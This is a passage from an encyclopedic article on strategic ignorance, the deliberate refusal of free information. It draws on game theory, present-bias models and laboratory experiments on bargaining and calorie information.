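# Strategic ignorance: choosing not to inspect a counterpart

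## How refusing free information can help

Strategic ignorance is the choice to leave free, useful information unread because having it would change someone's behaviour for the worse. The behaviour may be the chooser's own or that of another party who responds to what the chooser knows. For example, a negotiator might leave a rival's final demand in its envelope, or a manager might ask not to hear why a deadline slipped, so that no excuse can soften the penalty. Economists have studied such choices since the 1950s, mostly with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Psychologists and lawyers have also written about them, and the same choice arises for programs that could read one another's source code before interacting. In many of these cases the unread information concerns a counterpart, the other person, firm or program involved.

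The choice is puzzling because the standard theory of rational decision seems to rule it out.

### Why a lone decision-maker should always look

A buyer is considering a second-hand van that has a 60% chance of being sound. Buying it brings a gain of 100 if it is sound and a loss of 80 if it is not, while walking away brings 0. Without more information, the buyer should buy, for an expected gain of 60 − 32 = 28. Now a mechanic offers a free report that is right three times in four, whether or not the van is sound. The table splits each act's expected payoff by the report's result.

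| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 37 | −9 | 28 |
| Walk away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A buyer who ignores the report has to pick one row, and the better row has an expected gain of 28. Reading the report lets the buyer pick the better entry in each column, buying after a favourable report and walking away after an unfavourable one, which raises the expected gain to 37. A perfect report would raise it to 60. A report that is right only 60% of the time would leave it at 28, because the buyer would go ahead after either result. Reading the report never lowers the expected gain, however inaccurate the report is.

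The statistician I. J. Good published the general proof in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and identifies forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage. Let f(j, k) be the entry in row j and column k of a table like the one above. It is the sum, over all possible states of the world, of the payoff of act j in that state times the joint probability of that state and result k. The left-hand side below is the value of looking before choosing, and the right-hand side is the value of choosing without looking.

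Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The inequality holds for any numbers, since the act that does best overall is still available after every result. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes Savage on this point: "the person is free to ignore the observation." The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the observation is.

David Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this to comparisons between sources of information. If anyone holding one source could produce a second, noisier one by scrambling it, then every expected-payoff maximiser does at least as well with the first source in every decision problem. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if everyone would do at least as well with one source in every problem, the other must be a scrambled version of it.

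Wheeler lists three conditions for Good's result. The agent must be certain of choosing the best act when the time comes, have stable preferences, and update beliefs by the ordinary rule of conditional probability. The agent's choice must also leave the state of the world unchanged, as when reading the mechanic's report does not affect the van. Wheeler also argues that the principle can fail even for a solitary agent, if that agent's uncertainty is represented by a range of probabilities rather than a single number. The failures that matter for strategic ignorance do not depend on this dispute about how to represent uncertainty, because they require only a second player.

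### Two players and a card

A simple card game shows how free information can hurt a player. A card lies face down, equally likely to be red or black. Ann names a colour aloud, and then Ben names one. If both are right, each gets 1. If only one is right, that player gets 50 and the other gets nothing. If both are wrong, neither gets anything.

Suppose neither Ann nor Ben has seen the card. Ben can copy Ann's colour, which gives him an even chance of winning 1, or name the other colour, which gives him an even chance of winning 50. He names the other colour, so exactly one of them is right and each can expect 25.

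Now suppose Ann looks at the card first and Ben sees her do it. Whatever Ben does, she does better by naming the true colour, since a wrong call pays her nothing. Ben can work this out, so he copies her. Both are right and get 1 each. Although Ann's look was free and perfectly accurate, both are 24 worse off than if she hadn't looked.

Savage's solution of ignoring the information does not work here. Ann would like to ignore what she saw and call a colour at random, but Ben has no reason to believe that she will, and if he did believe it, she would do better to call the true colour and collect 50. Martin Osborne's game theory textbook, which Wheeler also quotes, distinguishes the two settings on the ground that a player with more information may be worse off when the other players know she has it.

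The effect of seeing the card depends on who sees it and who knows that they have. If Ann peeks without Ben knowing, he still names the other colour, and she gets 50 for certain. If Ben openly sees the card, he always names it correctly and Ann has to guess, so he can expect 25.5 and she can expect 0.5. The same information can therefore hurt both players, help the one who learns it, or hurt only the one who doesn't. In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997) construct examples of nearly every combination, including games in which information benefits only the player who does not receive it. The only exception is zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and then only if the players start from the same beliefs. They conclude that the effect of information depends on what players know about each other's knowledge.

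*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) notes that information can have negative value even when the informed and uninformed games each have only one plausible equilibrium. An equilibrium, which game theorists use to predict play, is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing theirs alone. Many games have several, and a careless analyst could make information look harmful by comparing a good equilibrium of the uninformed game with a bad one of the informed game, but this mistake isn't possible when each game has only one plausible equilibrium.

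Neyman (1991) objects in *The Positive Value of Information* that the usual demonstration compares two different games, when it should compare two situations inside one larger game. In that comparison, if only one player's information improves, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium. The theorem is correct, and it fits the card game, where Ann is not harmed by peeking secretly. Looking openly hurts her only because Ben then knows she has seen the card. Refusing information can still help in real life, because looking is often visible or at least easy to suspect.

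### What counts as strategic ignorance

As the card game illustrates, having information can hurt because other people respond to the fact that one has it. In the textbook case, used-car buyers who know that the dealer can tell a good car from a bad one fear paying the good-car price for a bad car, and some stay away. Warranties are the usual remedy, but Wheeler points out that the market would also recover if dealers knew as little as their customers. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) models a similar problem. A proposer selects a policy from a basket and puts it to a responder, who has to allow for the possibility that the proposer picked it for its own ends. Under some conditions the proposer gains by committing not to see the policies' characteristics, and under some conditions the responder prefers that too.

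Information can also hurt someone whose preferences change over time, by tempting their later self to abandon a sensible plan. And it can hurt by removing an excuse, because a person who does not know how an act affects others keeps what psychologists call moral wiggle room, the freedom to act selfishly without feeling or looking selfish.

In all three cases, the information is free and relevant to a decision, and the reason for refusing it is what someone would do once it was obtained. These conditions distinguish strategic ignorance from several related concepts.

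Rational ignorance, a term that goes back to Anthony Downs's work on voters in the 1950s, means choosing not to learn something because it would take more time or effort than it is worth. A voter who skips the party manifestos for this reason would still accept the information if learning it took no time or effort, whereas Ann would refuse it. Non-disclosure means knowing something and not revealing it. A house buyer who keeps their top price to themselves can still use that information.

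The most closely related concept comes from *Strategic Information Asceticism* (Allenbach and Zeckhauser, 2026), which applies the term in its title to people who forgo valuable information because others might obtain it through leaks, monitoring or compulsory disclosure and use it against them. Its examples include Apple, which kept outside testing of the first iPhone to a minimum, and OpenAI, which released ChatGPT suddenly when it could have tested it more widely. Allenbach and Zeckhauser argue that both products were worse as a result.

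A companion essay, *The Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life* (2026), gives a numerical example. A start-up that wants a city contract can first run a pilot, which produces a score between 0 and 100 for how attractive the market is. If it skips the pilot, it bids anyway and has an expected payoff of 125. If it runs the pilot and can keep the results private, its expected payoff is between 128 and 129. But if a public-records law gives the results to a competitor, a high score brings the competitor into the bidding, and the start-up's expected payoff falls to about 112. The start-up should therefore run the pilot only if it thinks it has at least a 77% chance of keeping the results private.

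The two ideas differ in whether keeping the information perfectly secret would help. If the start-up could keep its results secret, it would run the pilot even though the competitor would know it had done so, because the harm came from the competitor reading the results. Keeping the card's contents secret would not help Ann, because she is hurt by Ben knowing that she has looked.

The same refusal can fall into different categories depending on the reason for it. Allenbach and Zeckhauser consider people at genetic risk of Huntington's disease, fewer than one in ten of whom take a cheap and accurate test for it. Someone who refuses because bad news would be unbearable is protecting their feelings. This has nothing to do with anyone's behaviour, so it is neither asceticism nor strategic ignorance. Someone who refuses in case the result leaks to an insurer is an information ascetic. If insurers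 charged more to anyone who had taken the test and would not show the result, having looked would itself cost money, and refusing would be strategic ignorance. Refusing is also strategic ignorance for a person who fears that a bad result would lead them to throw away their savings. An observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell which category it belongs to.

A patent case is harder to classify. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, decided in 2011, the US Supreme Court held a company liable for infringement because it had deliberately avoided checking whether a rival held a patent. The check was feasible and the answer would have been useful. The company probably avoided it because courts treat knowing infringers more harshly. That harsher treatment is a response to the knowledge itself, so the case fits strategic ignorance. But a court would learn what the company knew by obtaining its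 records, which is the ascetic's worry, and Allenbach and Zeckhauser put the case under their own heading. Both labels seem defensible. The court applied the doctrine of wilful blindness, which is meant to make the tactic useless by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

### Ignorance as a way of binding oneself

Someone might choose to know less, rather than promise not to use what they know, because the promise may not be believable. The standard illustration of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In each cell of the payoff table, A's payoff comes first.

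| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by defecting (5 rather than 3 if B cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if B defects), and the same is true of B. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. A promise to cooperate changes nothing, since each player would gain by breaking it. A commitment would help. To make a commitment is to remove or penalise some of one's own later options so that others will act on it. If each player could bind itself to cooperate provided the other did the same, both would get 3.

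Not knowing the other player's move does not help in this game, because a player will defect whether or not they see it. Ignorance can work as a commitment only if the missing information would otherwise change what the player wants to do.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. Paying even $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea as a graduate student from reviews of the founding book of game theory, then saw it borne out during five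 years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which Myerson credits with a fundamental influence on game theory in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009).

Schelling's essay discusses ignorance only briefly. He imagines two people who bargain by letter, each able to make a binding final offer by signing it. The advantage may go to the one who cannot receive messages, provided the other knows this, because no letter can deter that person from signing. A threat also has to reach its target before it can change what the target does, so a person who is unreachable, or who has cut the lines of communication, may never receive one. Schelling thought cutting the lines could work even when the motive was obvious. Pretending not to understand might also work, but "best of all may be genuine ignorance, obstinacy, or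 simple disbelief", because these are more convincing than pretence.

He gave two warnings. First, ignorance has to be in place before the other side commits itself. Being out of town when the messenger arrives does not help if the sender can no longer withdraw the threat. Second, if the other side is not convinced of the ignorance and commits anyway, both sides lose.

Most of Schelling's examples involve people who cannot receive a message. *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2022) gives a clearer example of someone who could read a document but refuses. A government agency wants to buy internet service and does not know which of two technical solutions it needs. It can publish a free report from which bidders could work out the right solution. A small company must decide before the auction whether to invest in one of the solutions, while a large company decides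 whether to bid high or low.

| Small company | Large company bids high | Large company bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Invests in the right solution | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Does not invest | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Invests in the wrong solution | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

If the small company has read the report, its best choice is to invest in the right solution, whatever the large company bids. The large company foresees this and bids low, so each gets 1. Both would prefer the outcome worth 2 each, but an informed small company cannot credibly promise not to invest. Without the report, the small company would have to guess between two equally likely solutions. Investing would then average 1.5 against a high bid and −0.5 against a low one, while not investing would bring 2 against a high bid and 0 against a low one. The uninformed company therefore doesn't invest, so the large company can safely bid high, and the small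 company gets 2 instead of 1. The agency gets neither the low bids nor the tailored solution it wanted.

Refusing the report helps only if others can see the refusal and it cannot be reversed. Otherwise, as Taneva and Wiseman point out, it could not influence anyone else's choice, and the small company, like the buyer of the van, would never do worse by reading the report than by ignoring it. They suggest that the small company could submit its bid before the report comes out, or immediately after. It needs some commitment of this kind because, once the large company has settled on a high bid, the small company would do better to read the report in secret and invest, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. The large company can anticipate this, so it would not rely on a refusal that could be reversed.

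## Avoiding information to control one's own later choices

The small company refused the report to influence a rival, but a person can also refuse information to influence their own later choices. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) treats such a person as a series of selves, one for each date, who play a game with one another. One of its examples, retold in *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), is a non-smoker who overestimates the health risk of smoking. A more accurate figure might tempt this person to start, so they avoid looking it up.

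### How two selves come to disagree

The selves disagree because of present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Economists usually represent it with two numbers. An ordinary discount factor, δ, shrinks a payoff a little more for each period of delay. A second factor, β, multiplies every future payoff by the same fraction, whether the payoff arrives tomorrow or in ten years. At date t, a stream of payoffs u is therefore worth

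uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …)

A person whose β is 1 makes plans and keeps to them. If β is 1/2, anything that happens today counts twice as much as anything later, so a person can sincerely plan on Monday to resist a temptation on Tuesday, then give in without having learned anything new.

Suppose that smoking a cigarette at a party on Tuesday gives pleasure worth 1 and, with probability q, causes harm worth 4 later. Let β be 1/2 and, for simplicity, let δ be 1. On Tuesday the pleasure counts in full and the expected harm counts half, so smoking is worth 1 − 2q and the person abstains only if q is at least 1/2. On Monday both the pleasure and the harm lie in the future, so β halves them equally and the comparison depends on 1 − 4q. On Monday, therefore, the person wants to abstain on Tuesday whenever q exceeds 1/4.

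The table shows what Tuesday's self would do after learning q and how each self values the cigarette. Monday's figures omit the factor of 1/2 that multiplies all of them.

| True value of q | Tuesday's choice if q is known | Value of smoking on Tuesday | Value of smoking on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Smoke | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | Smoke | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | Abstain | −0.8 | −2.6 |

Now suppose the person knows on Monday that q is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, and could read a free leaflet that gives the true value. Without the leaflet, Tuesday's self uses the average, 0.6, and abstains. With it, Tuesday's self still abstains if q is 0.9 but smokes if q is 0.3, which Monday's self would regret. The leaflet has a 50% chance of causing a loss of 0.2 and no chance of helping, so on Monday it is worth −0.1.

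If the lower figure is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the average is 0.5 and an uninformed Tuesday self still only just abstains. But the leaflet has an even chance of revealing a risk so small that both selves want the cigarette, which is then worth 0.3 on Monday, so the person should read the leaflet.

### When refusing is worthwhile

Refusing the information can help only if the later self would abstain without it. In that case, the earlier self's value from looking is as follows, where p(q) is the probability of each possible risk q.

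Σ p(q)(1 − 4q) over all q below 1/4, minus Σ p(q)(4q − 1) over all q between 1/4 and 1/2

The positive part is the gain from consuming when both selves think it worthwhile, and the negative part is the loss in cases where they disagree. The person should refuse the information if the loss is larger than the gain. As β approaches 1, the range of cases where the selves disagree shrinks to nothing and Good's result applies again.

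If the average risk is below 1/2, an uninformed later self will consume anyway. Information can then only help, because its only possible effect is to make the later self stop when the risk turns out to be high. Golman and colleagues similarly point out that, in dealings between people, ignorance commits a player only to what would be best given prior beliefs. Ignorance can keep a frightened non-smoker from starting, but it won't stop someone who already thinks smoking is fairly safe.

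A vague report can be better than either a precise one or none. If q is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9, an uninformed Tuesday self smokes, which Monday's self values as an expected loss of 0.73. A leaflet giving the exact risk would produce an expected gain of 0.13. A leaflet revealing only whether the risk was 0.1 would produce a gain of 0.2, because a reader who learned that it was higher would use the average of the other two values, 0.6, and abstain. This reverses Blackwell's ranking, in which a scrambled version of a source is never more useful than the source itself.

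*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) applies the same reasoning to work. Suppose a task takes 1 unit of effort now and brings a benefit of 4 later if it succeeds. With β at 1/2, the later self works only if the chance of success is above 1/2, while the earlier self wants the work done whenever it is above 1/4. Someone who believes their chance is 0.6 will make the effort. If an aptitude test then shows that the true chance is 0.4, they will give up a project with a net value of 0.6 to their earlier self (0.4 × 4 − 1). If the test shows a chance of 0.1, it saves them from wasting their effort.

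Bénabou and Tirole prove that if one person would refuse such a test to protect their motivation, so would anyone who started out more confident, meaning roughly that each higher level of ability is relatively more likely. A confident person who gets a discouraging result is more likely to be mediocre than hopeless, and mediocre results are the harmful ones. People too unsure of themselves to make the effort anyway have nothing to lose from feedback and should be eager for it.

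Some evidence suggests that feedback has this effect on motivation. Golman and colleagues describe a study by Goulas and Megalokonomou of Greek students who sat a national exam twice. Some cohorts saw how they had done relative to their peers after the first sitting, and later cohorts did not. Low achievers who saw their position did 0.3 standard deviations worse the next time than low achievers who didn't, while high achievers who saw theirs did 0.2 better. The students did not choose whether to look, so the study shows a reason to refuse feedback but not that anyone refuses it for that reason.

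### Do people refuse information for self-discipline?

Huck, Szech and Wenner gave people that choice in a laboratory experiment that Golman and colleagues also describe. Participants did tedious tasks for either €1 or €0.10 each. Some could choose whether to learn their rate before starting, and 31.6% of them declined. Many of those who declined said afterwards that they had not wanted a low rate to discourage them or a high one to put them under pressure. As a group, those who declined did as well as people who knew they were on the high rate, and significantly better than people who knew they were on the low one. They may already have been more diligent, which would account for part of the gap, but the reasons they gave are close to Bénabou and Tirole's.

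Woolley and Risen found a similar pattern with a moral temptation. They offered museum visitors a free bet on a student's grade, with a prize of up to $25, and let them find out the exact prize before deciding. The share who avoided finding out rose from 42.9% when the bet paid out if the student did well to 57.8% when it paid out if the student did badly, apparently because visitors did not want a large prize to tempt them to bet against the student.

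The best-known experiments on this subject are about food, and they mostly show people using ignorance to indulge themselves. In *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, a 2013 working paper that became a journal article in 2016, Thunström, Nordström and colleagues offered 148 people in Stockholm a choice of two lunches, one with 900 calories and the other with 490, without telling them which was which. After everyone had chosen, the researchers told a control group of 55 the answer. The other 93 could take either a sheet with the answer or a blank one, and 58% took the blank. Everyone could then switch meals, and the researchers weighed the leftovers. The results for diners who first picked the 900-calorie meal were as follows.

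| Group | Diners | Average calories eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Told the answer | 36 | 558 |
| Offered the answer and took it | 27 | 546 |
| Offered the answer and declined it | 29 | 798 |

The diners who declined the information were not a random sample, and may have been hungrier or less concerned about their weight. But diners were randomly assigned to be offered the choice or simply told, so the difference between these two groups shows that being able to avoid the information led people to eat more. Those offered the choice ate 676 calories on average, 118 more than those who were told.

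This is the opposite of what Carrillo and Mariotti's non-smoker wants from ignorance, as Thunström and colleagues acknowledge. Their diner is about to eat and has no later self to restrain at this meal. Present bias alone would give the diner no reason to refuse free information, so their model adds guilt about eating more than planned and assumes that not knowing the calories reduces that guilt. In this model, the blank sheet is more attractive to diners who are more present-biased.

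Their evidence for the link with present bias is weak. They estimated each person's β from hypothetical choices between sums of money at different dates, and the average was almost exactly 1, which means no present bias. A fall of 0.01 in β went with a rise of about 8 percentage points in the chance of declining, but only after they dropped five people with extreme values.

The same team, Nordström, Thunström and colleagues (2020), ran a second experiment to find out why people decline information, reported in *Strategic ignorance of health risk*. They gave lunch to 201 people in Copenhagen and added a group that had no way to get the information. Of the 96 people with a choice, 46% declined. Neither a standard self-control questionnaire nor a measure of present bias based on real payments reliably predicted who declined.

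An explanation based on beliefs fit the results better. After the meal, people who had declined the information guessed on average that their lunch contained 550 calories, while people who had never had the option guessed 650. If beliefs had played no part in the decision to decline, the two averages should have been about the same. Nordström and colleagues conclude that people stayed ignorant so that they could go on believing their favourite meal was the light one, and worry less about eating it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study did not reward accurate guesses and some people named figures that matched neither meal. If the conclusion is right, the Copenhagen diners were mainly protecting a pleasant belief, and eating more was a side effect.

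Why people avoid information matters for policy. Among diners in Copenhagen who had initially chosen the richer meal, those told which meal was richer ate 458 calories, those who could not find out ate 608, and those who could choose whether to find out ate 585, so an optional label was hardly better than none. Making labels harder to ignore might help people who decline information because of weak self-control, but Nordström and colleagues point out that it could make people worse off if they have knowingly accepted some health risk in return for less anxiety.

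Neither lunch experiment is a good test of self-discipline, because both asked people to decide whether they wanted the information when the food was already in front of them, whereas in Carrillo and Mariotti's account the earlier self wants to stay ignorant. A better test would ask some people the day before and others at the table. If ignorance is a form of discipline, present-biased people should be especially likely to decline the information when asked in advance.

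### Why the later self might look anyway

The main objection to Carrillo and Mariotti's idea is that a self too weak to resist overconsuming may also be too weak to resist looking at the information. Someone who refuses the leaflet on Monday can still pick it up at the party. Reading it has an even chance of revealing a risk of 0.3, in which case Tuesday's self would smoke and gain 0.4, so the leaflet is worth 0.2 to that self. Free information can't hurt Tuesday's self, just as it couldn't hurt the van buyer.

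In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, a person cannot commit to future consumption or learning, and learning is free. They show that there can still be equilibria in which each of the person's successive selves stops learning before the facts are fully known, and that all the selves do better in these than in the equilibrium with complete learning.

A repeated version of the cigarette example shows how this is possible. Suppose each party has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so the person always expects nine more. If the leaflet reveals a risk of 0.3, tonight's cigarette is worth 0.4. But the person will remember the figure and smoke at every later party too. Tonight's self values each of those future cigarettes at half of −0.2, or −0.1, for a total of −0.9 over nine parties. Reading the leaflet therefore carries an even chance of a net loss of 0.5 (0.4 − 0.9), so tonight's self chooses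 not to read it, even when cigarettes are available.

This restraint is fragile because it depends on expecting one's later selves to show it too. If the next self will look anyway, holding out tonight only means missing a cigarette, and looking is better by 0.2. There is therefore also an equilibrium in which every self looks right away. If the person knows which party will be the last, no self holds out. The last self looks because it has no later selves to worry about, the self before expects this and looks too, and so on back to the first party.

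An external obstacle would be more reliable than the person's own resolve. In the one-party example, any inconvenience that lowers the payoff of Tuesday's self by more than 0.2 is enough to keep the leaflet unread. A delay also works. If the leaflet takes a day to arrive, only an earlier self can order it in time, and that self does not want it. This holds even when the person knows which party is the last, because by then it is too late to order.

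Someone can also delay getting information until they can no longer act on it. Golman and colleagues give the example of a gambler who wants to bet on a team to win two games, but suspects that if it wins the first, he will want to keep his money rather than stake it on the second. He can put off watching the first game until betting on the second has closed.

Information about oneself is easier to avoid than published facts about smoking, because it may not exist until someone takes a test. People sometimes take the test but make its result less informative. In an experiment, Berglas and Jones praised participants for their answers to questions that, for some of them, had no solution. Before a second test, those who had faced the impossible questions were more likely to choose a drug that supposedly impaired performance. Bénabou and Tirole show that a present-biased person may accept such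 a handicap to protect their motivation, since a bad result under the drug reveals little about ability.

Trying to forget bad news works less well than not looking in the first place. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can make themselves less likely to remember bad news, but they know they do this. Someone who remembers only praise therefore has to wonder whether they have forgotten criticism, which lowers their confidence even if they were never criticized.

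## Refusing to see a rival's demand in bargaining

A negotiator who refuses to look at a rival's demand is trying to influence the rival, whereas someone who avoids a leaflet is trying to influence their own later choices. The rival may ask for less after seeing the refusal. A simple model of this is the demand game, in which two players claim shares of a fixed sum.

Suppose the sum is 100 points. The first mover makes a demand, and then the second mover makes one. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they asked for. If they add up to more, neither gets anything.

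A second mover who sees the first demand can do no better than ask for whatever is left. The first mover expects this, so they ask for 99 and leave 1. The second mover could threaten to reject any demand above 50, but carrying out the threat would mean giving up the remaining points, so a first mover who thinks the other cares only about points will ignore it.

If the second mover cannot see the first demand, the two are in effect moving at the same time. The first mover can no longer ask for 99 and count on the other to ask for only 1, because the other won't know what the first demand was. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 form an equilibrium. If the second mover is going to ask for 30, for example, the first mover should ask for 70. To choose among these equilibria, Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, assume that both players ask for 50. An equal split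 is what Schelling called a focal point, an outcome that people converge on because it stands out. It is the only equilibrium that gives both players the same amount, apart from an implausible one in which each asks for all 100 and both get nothing.

If uninformed players split equally, refusing to look raises the second mover's payoff from 1 to 50. The size of the gain depends on the equal split, but refusing would bring no less than looking even if uninformed players followed a harsh convention under which the second mover asked for only 1.

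Like the small company's refusal to read the report, this refusal works only if the other side knows about it in time. If it is hidden, there is still an equilibrium in which the second mover doesn't look and both ask for 50, even though looking could only help the second mover. First movers who can't observe the choice should therefore expect the second mover to look, and should ask for nearly everything.

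### Learning to refuse

Poulsen and Roos tested these predictions in Copenhagen in 2006 with 254 people, mostly students. Each person played 15 rounds in the same role, with a randomly chosen partner each round. They earned points, and 100 points were worth about $3.60. After every round, both players saw the two demands, what each had earned and whether the second mover had looked.

The game had four versions, each with different participants. In the first, the second mover chose whether to see the coming demand, and the first mover learned of this choice before making the demand. In the second, the second mover chose at the same point, but the first mover did not learn of the choice. In the third, the second mover chose after the first mover had made the demand. In the fourth, the second mover had no choice and always saw the demand.

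When the choice was visible, the share of second movers who refused to look rose from under 40% in the first round to over 85% by the end, with an average of 71% over all rounds. The average was 18% when the choice was hidden and 11% when the choice came after the demand. The table shows average demands and earnings in points.

| Version | Second mover | First mover's demand | Second mover's demand | First mover's earnings | Second mover's earnings | Total earned |
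|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible choice | Refused | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 | 92.4 |
| Visible choice | Looked | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| Hidden choice | Refused | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 | 45.2 |
| Hidden choice | Looked | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 80.3 |
| Choice after the demand | Refused | 59.5 | 48.7 | 28.3 | 25.9 | 54.2 |
| Choice after the demand | Looked | 59.5 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 34.6 | 80.9 |
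| No choice | Always looked | 60.2 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 34.6 | 83.5 |

A visible refusal led to equal splits, with first movers asking for exactly 50 in 90% of these cases and second movers in 88%. Second movers who refused earned 46.3 points on average, compared with 31.2 for those who looked. Second movers did badly when their refusal was hidden, because first movers still asked for about 60, second movers asked blindly for about 49, and the two demands often added up to more than 100.

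Second movers chose whether to refuse, so the gap between 46.3 and 31.2 might partly reflect differences between those who refused and those who looked. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem. Second movers with a visible choice, including those who looked, earned about 42 points on average, while those with no choice earned 34.6.

This gain is far smaller than the 49 points that the theory predicts, because first movers rarely risked asking for 99. In the version with no choice, about 22% of second movers facing a demand of 65 deliberately asked for more than the remaining 35, so that both players got nothing. At a demand of 80, 70% did so. A visible refusal to look mostly prevented such rejections, which is why first movers lost so little from it. They earned about 46 points whether the second mover refused or looked, about 3 fewer than in the version with no choice.

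Second movers were slow to learn the value of refusing. Their refusal rate rose by about 3.5 percentage points per round, and they became more likely to refuse if refusing had paid well before. Poulsen and Roos found no significant trend in demands over the 15 rounds, which suggests that first movers, by contrast, responded sensibly to a refusal from early on.

Learning may be slower in more complicated settings. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which two firms could choose their output early or wait. Choosing early was always better, but many participants waited, and the share who did so fell very slowly. This may be because they also had to work out how output affected profit, whereas a person dividing 100 points can easily see how moving second leaves them open to exploitation.

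### Making an offer without knowing what it is worth

A negotiator might know what is on offer but avoid learning how much it matters to the other side. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) studied this with 592 people in Cologne, each of whom played once. A proposer offered one of two options, and a responder accepted or rejected it. Rejection left both with nothing. The table gives the payoffs in euros if the responder accepted, with the proposer's first.

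| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 6, 1 | 6, 5 |
| Option B | 4, 5 | 4, 1 |

The two cases were equally likely, and the responder always knew which one applied. Option A was better for the proposer in both cases, but in case 1 it left the responder with only €1. A responder who cared only about money would accept even that, whether or not the proposer knew which case applied. Ignorance can help the proposer only if responders are less inclined to punish an unfair offer when the proposer did not know it was unfair.

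In some sessions, the proposer either knew the case automatically or had no way to find out. In others, the proposer could choose whether to find out, at no cost. The responder could see this choice in one version but not in another. In a third, attempts to find out failed half the time, so a responder facing an ignorant proposer could not tell whether the ignorance was deliberate. The next table shows how many responders were willing to accept €1 in case 1.

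| What the proposer knew | Willing to accept |
|---|---|
| Knew automatically | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Could not find out | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Visibly chose to find out | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Visibly chose not to find out | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Tried to find out and succeeded, where attempts could fail | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Did not know, where attempts could fail | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| Responder could not see the proposer's choice | 8 of 16 (50%) |

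Unavoidable ignorance clearly paid. Proposers who could not find out earned €5.69 on average, while those who knew automatically earned €5.19.

The evidence that deliberate ignorance benefits proposers is weaker. Responders were more willing to accept €1 from a proposer who had chosen not to find out (58%) than from one who had found out (40%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Hypothetical questions gave a clearer result. Of the 35 responders whose proposer had found out, 14 were willing to accept €1, but 21 said they would have accepted it from an ignorant proposer.

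Even with the higher acceptance rate, staying ignorant did not clearly raise a proposer's earnings. A proposer who visibly chose ignorance and offered option A could expect €3.50 in case 1 and €6 in case 2, an average of €4.75. Finding out and then offering whichever option was better for the responder would have earned €4 in case 1 and €6 in case 2, an average of €5. Conrads and Irlenbusch found no significant difference in earnings between informed and ignorant proposers in this version. In the version where attempts to find out could fail, proposers who did not know the case earned more than those who did, €5.20 against €4.83.

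Responders seem to have penalised proposers for choosing to find out. They were much less willing to accept €1 from proposers who had chosen to learn the case (40%) than from those who knew it automatically (69%). Someone who chooses to learn that an offer is unfair, and then makes it, looks worse than someone who could not help knowing. Ignorant proposers did no better with responders than those who knew automatically, so much of the advantage of deliberate ignorance in this experiment may lie in avoiding that penalty.

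This mechanism differs from the one in the demand game. There, a first mover facing someone who cannot see the demand has the same reason to ask for 50 whether the other player refused to look or had no chance to. Here, the responder is deciding whom to blame, so the reason for the ignorance matters a great deal, and a proposer does best if the ignorance could have been accidental.

When responders could see the choice, 23 of 95 proposers stayed ignorant, compared with 4 of 32 when responders could not see it. Of those 23, 19 believed that responders would accept €1 from an ignorant proposer, compared with only 26 of the 72 who chose to find out. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some proposers stayed ignorant to influence the responder and not just to spare their own conscience.

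The option to look can hurt the person who has it, even before they use it. Conrads and Irlenbusch describe an experiment by Poulsen and Tan in which responders set the smallest offer they would accept, and proposers chose whether to see that figure before making an offer. Responders set higher minimums when proposers had this option than when they did not. Proposers who looked offered only the minimum, so responders who expected this had a reason to raise it. About a third of proposers declined to look and offered half.

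A player may also be unsure about the structure of the interaction, including whether the two sides' interests conflict. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) gave pairs of participants two possible games and asked each person whether they wanted to learn, for free, which one they would play. Each participant was told the other's choice before play began. The experiment used three pairs of games: one with two common-interest games, one with two conflicting-interest games, and one with a game of each type.

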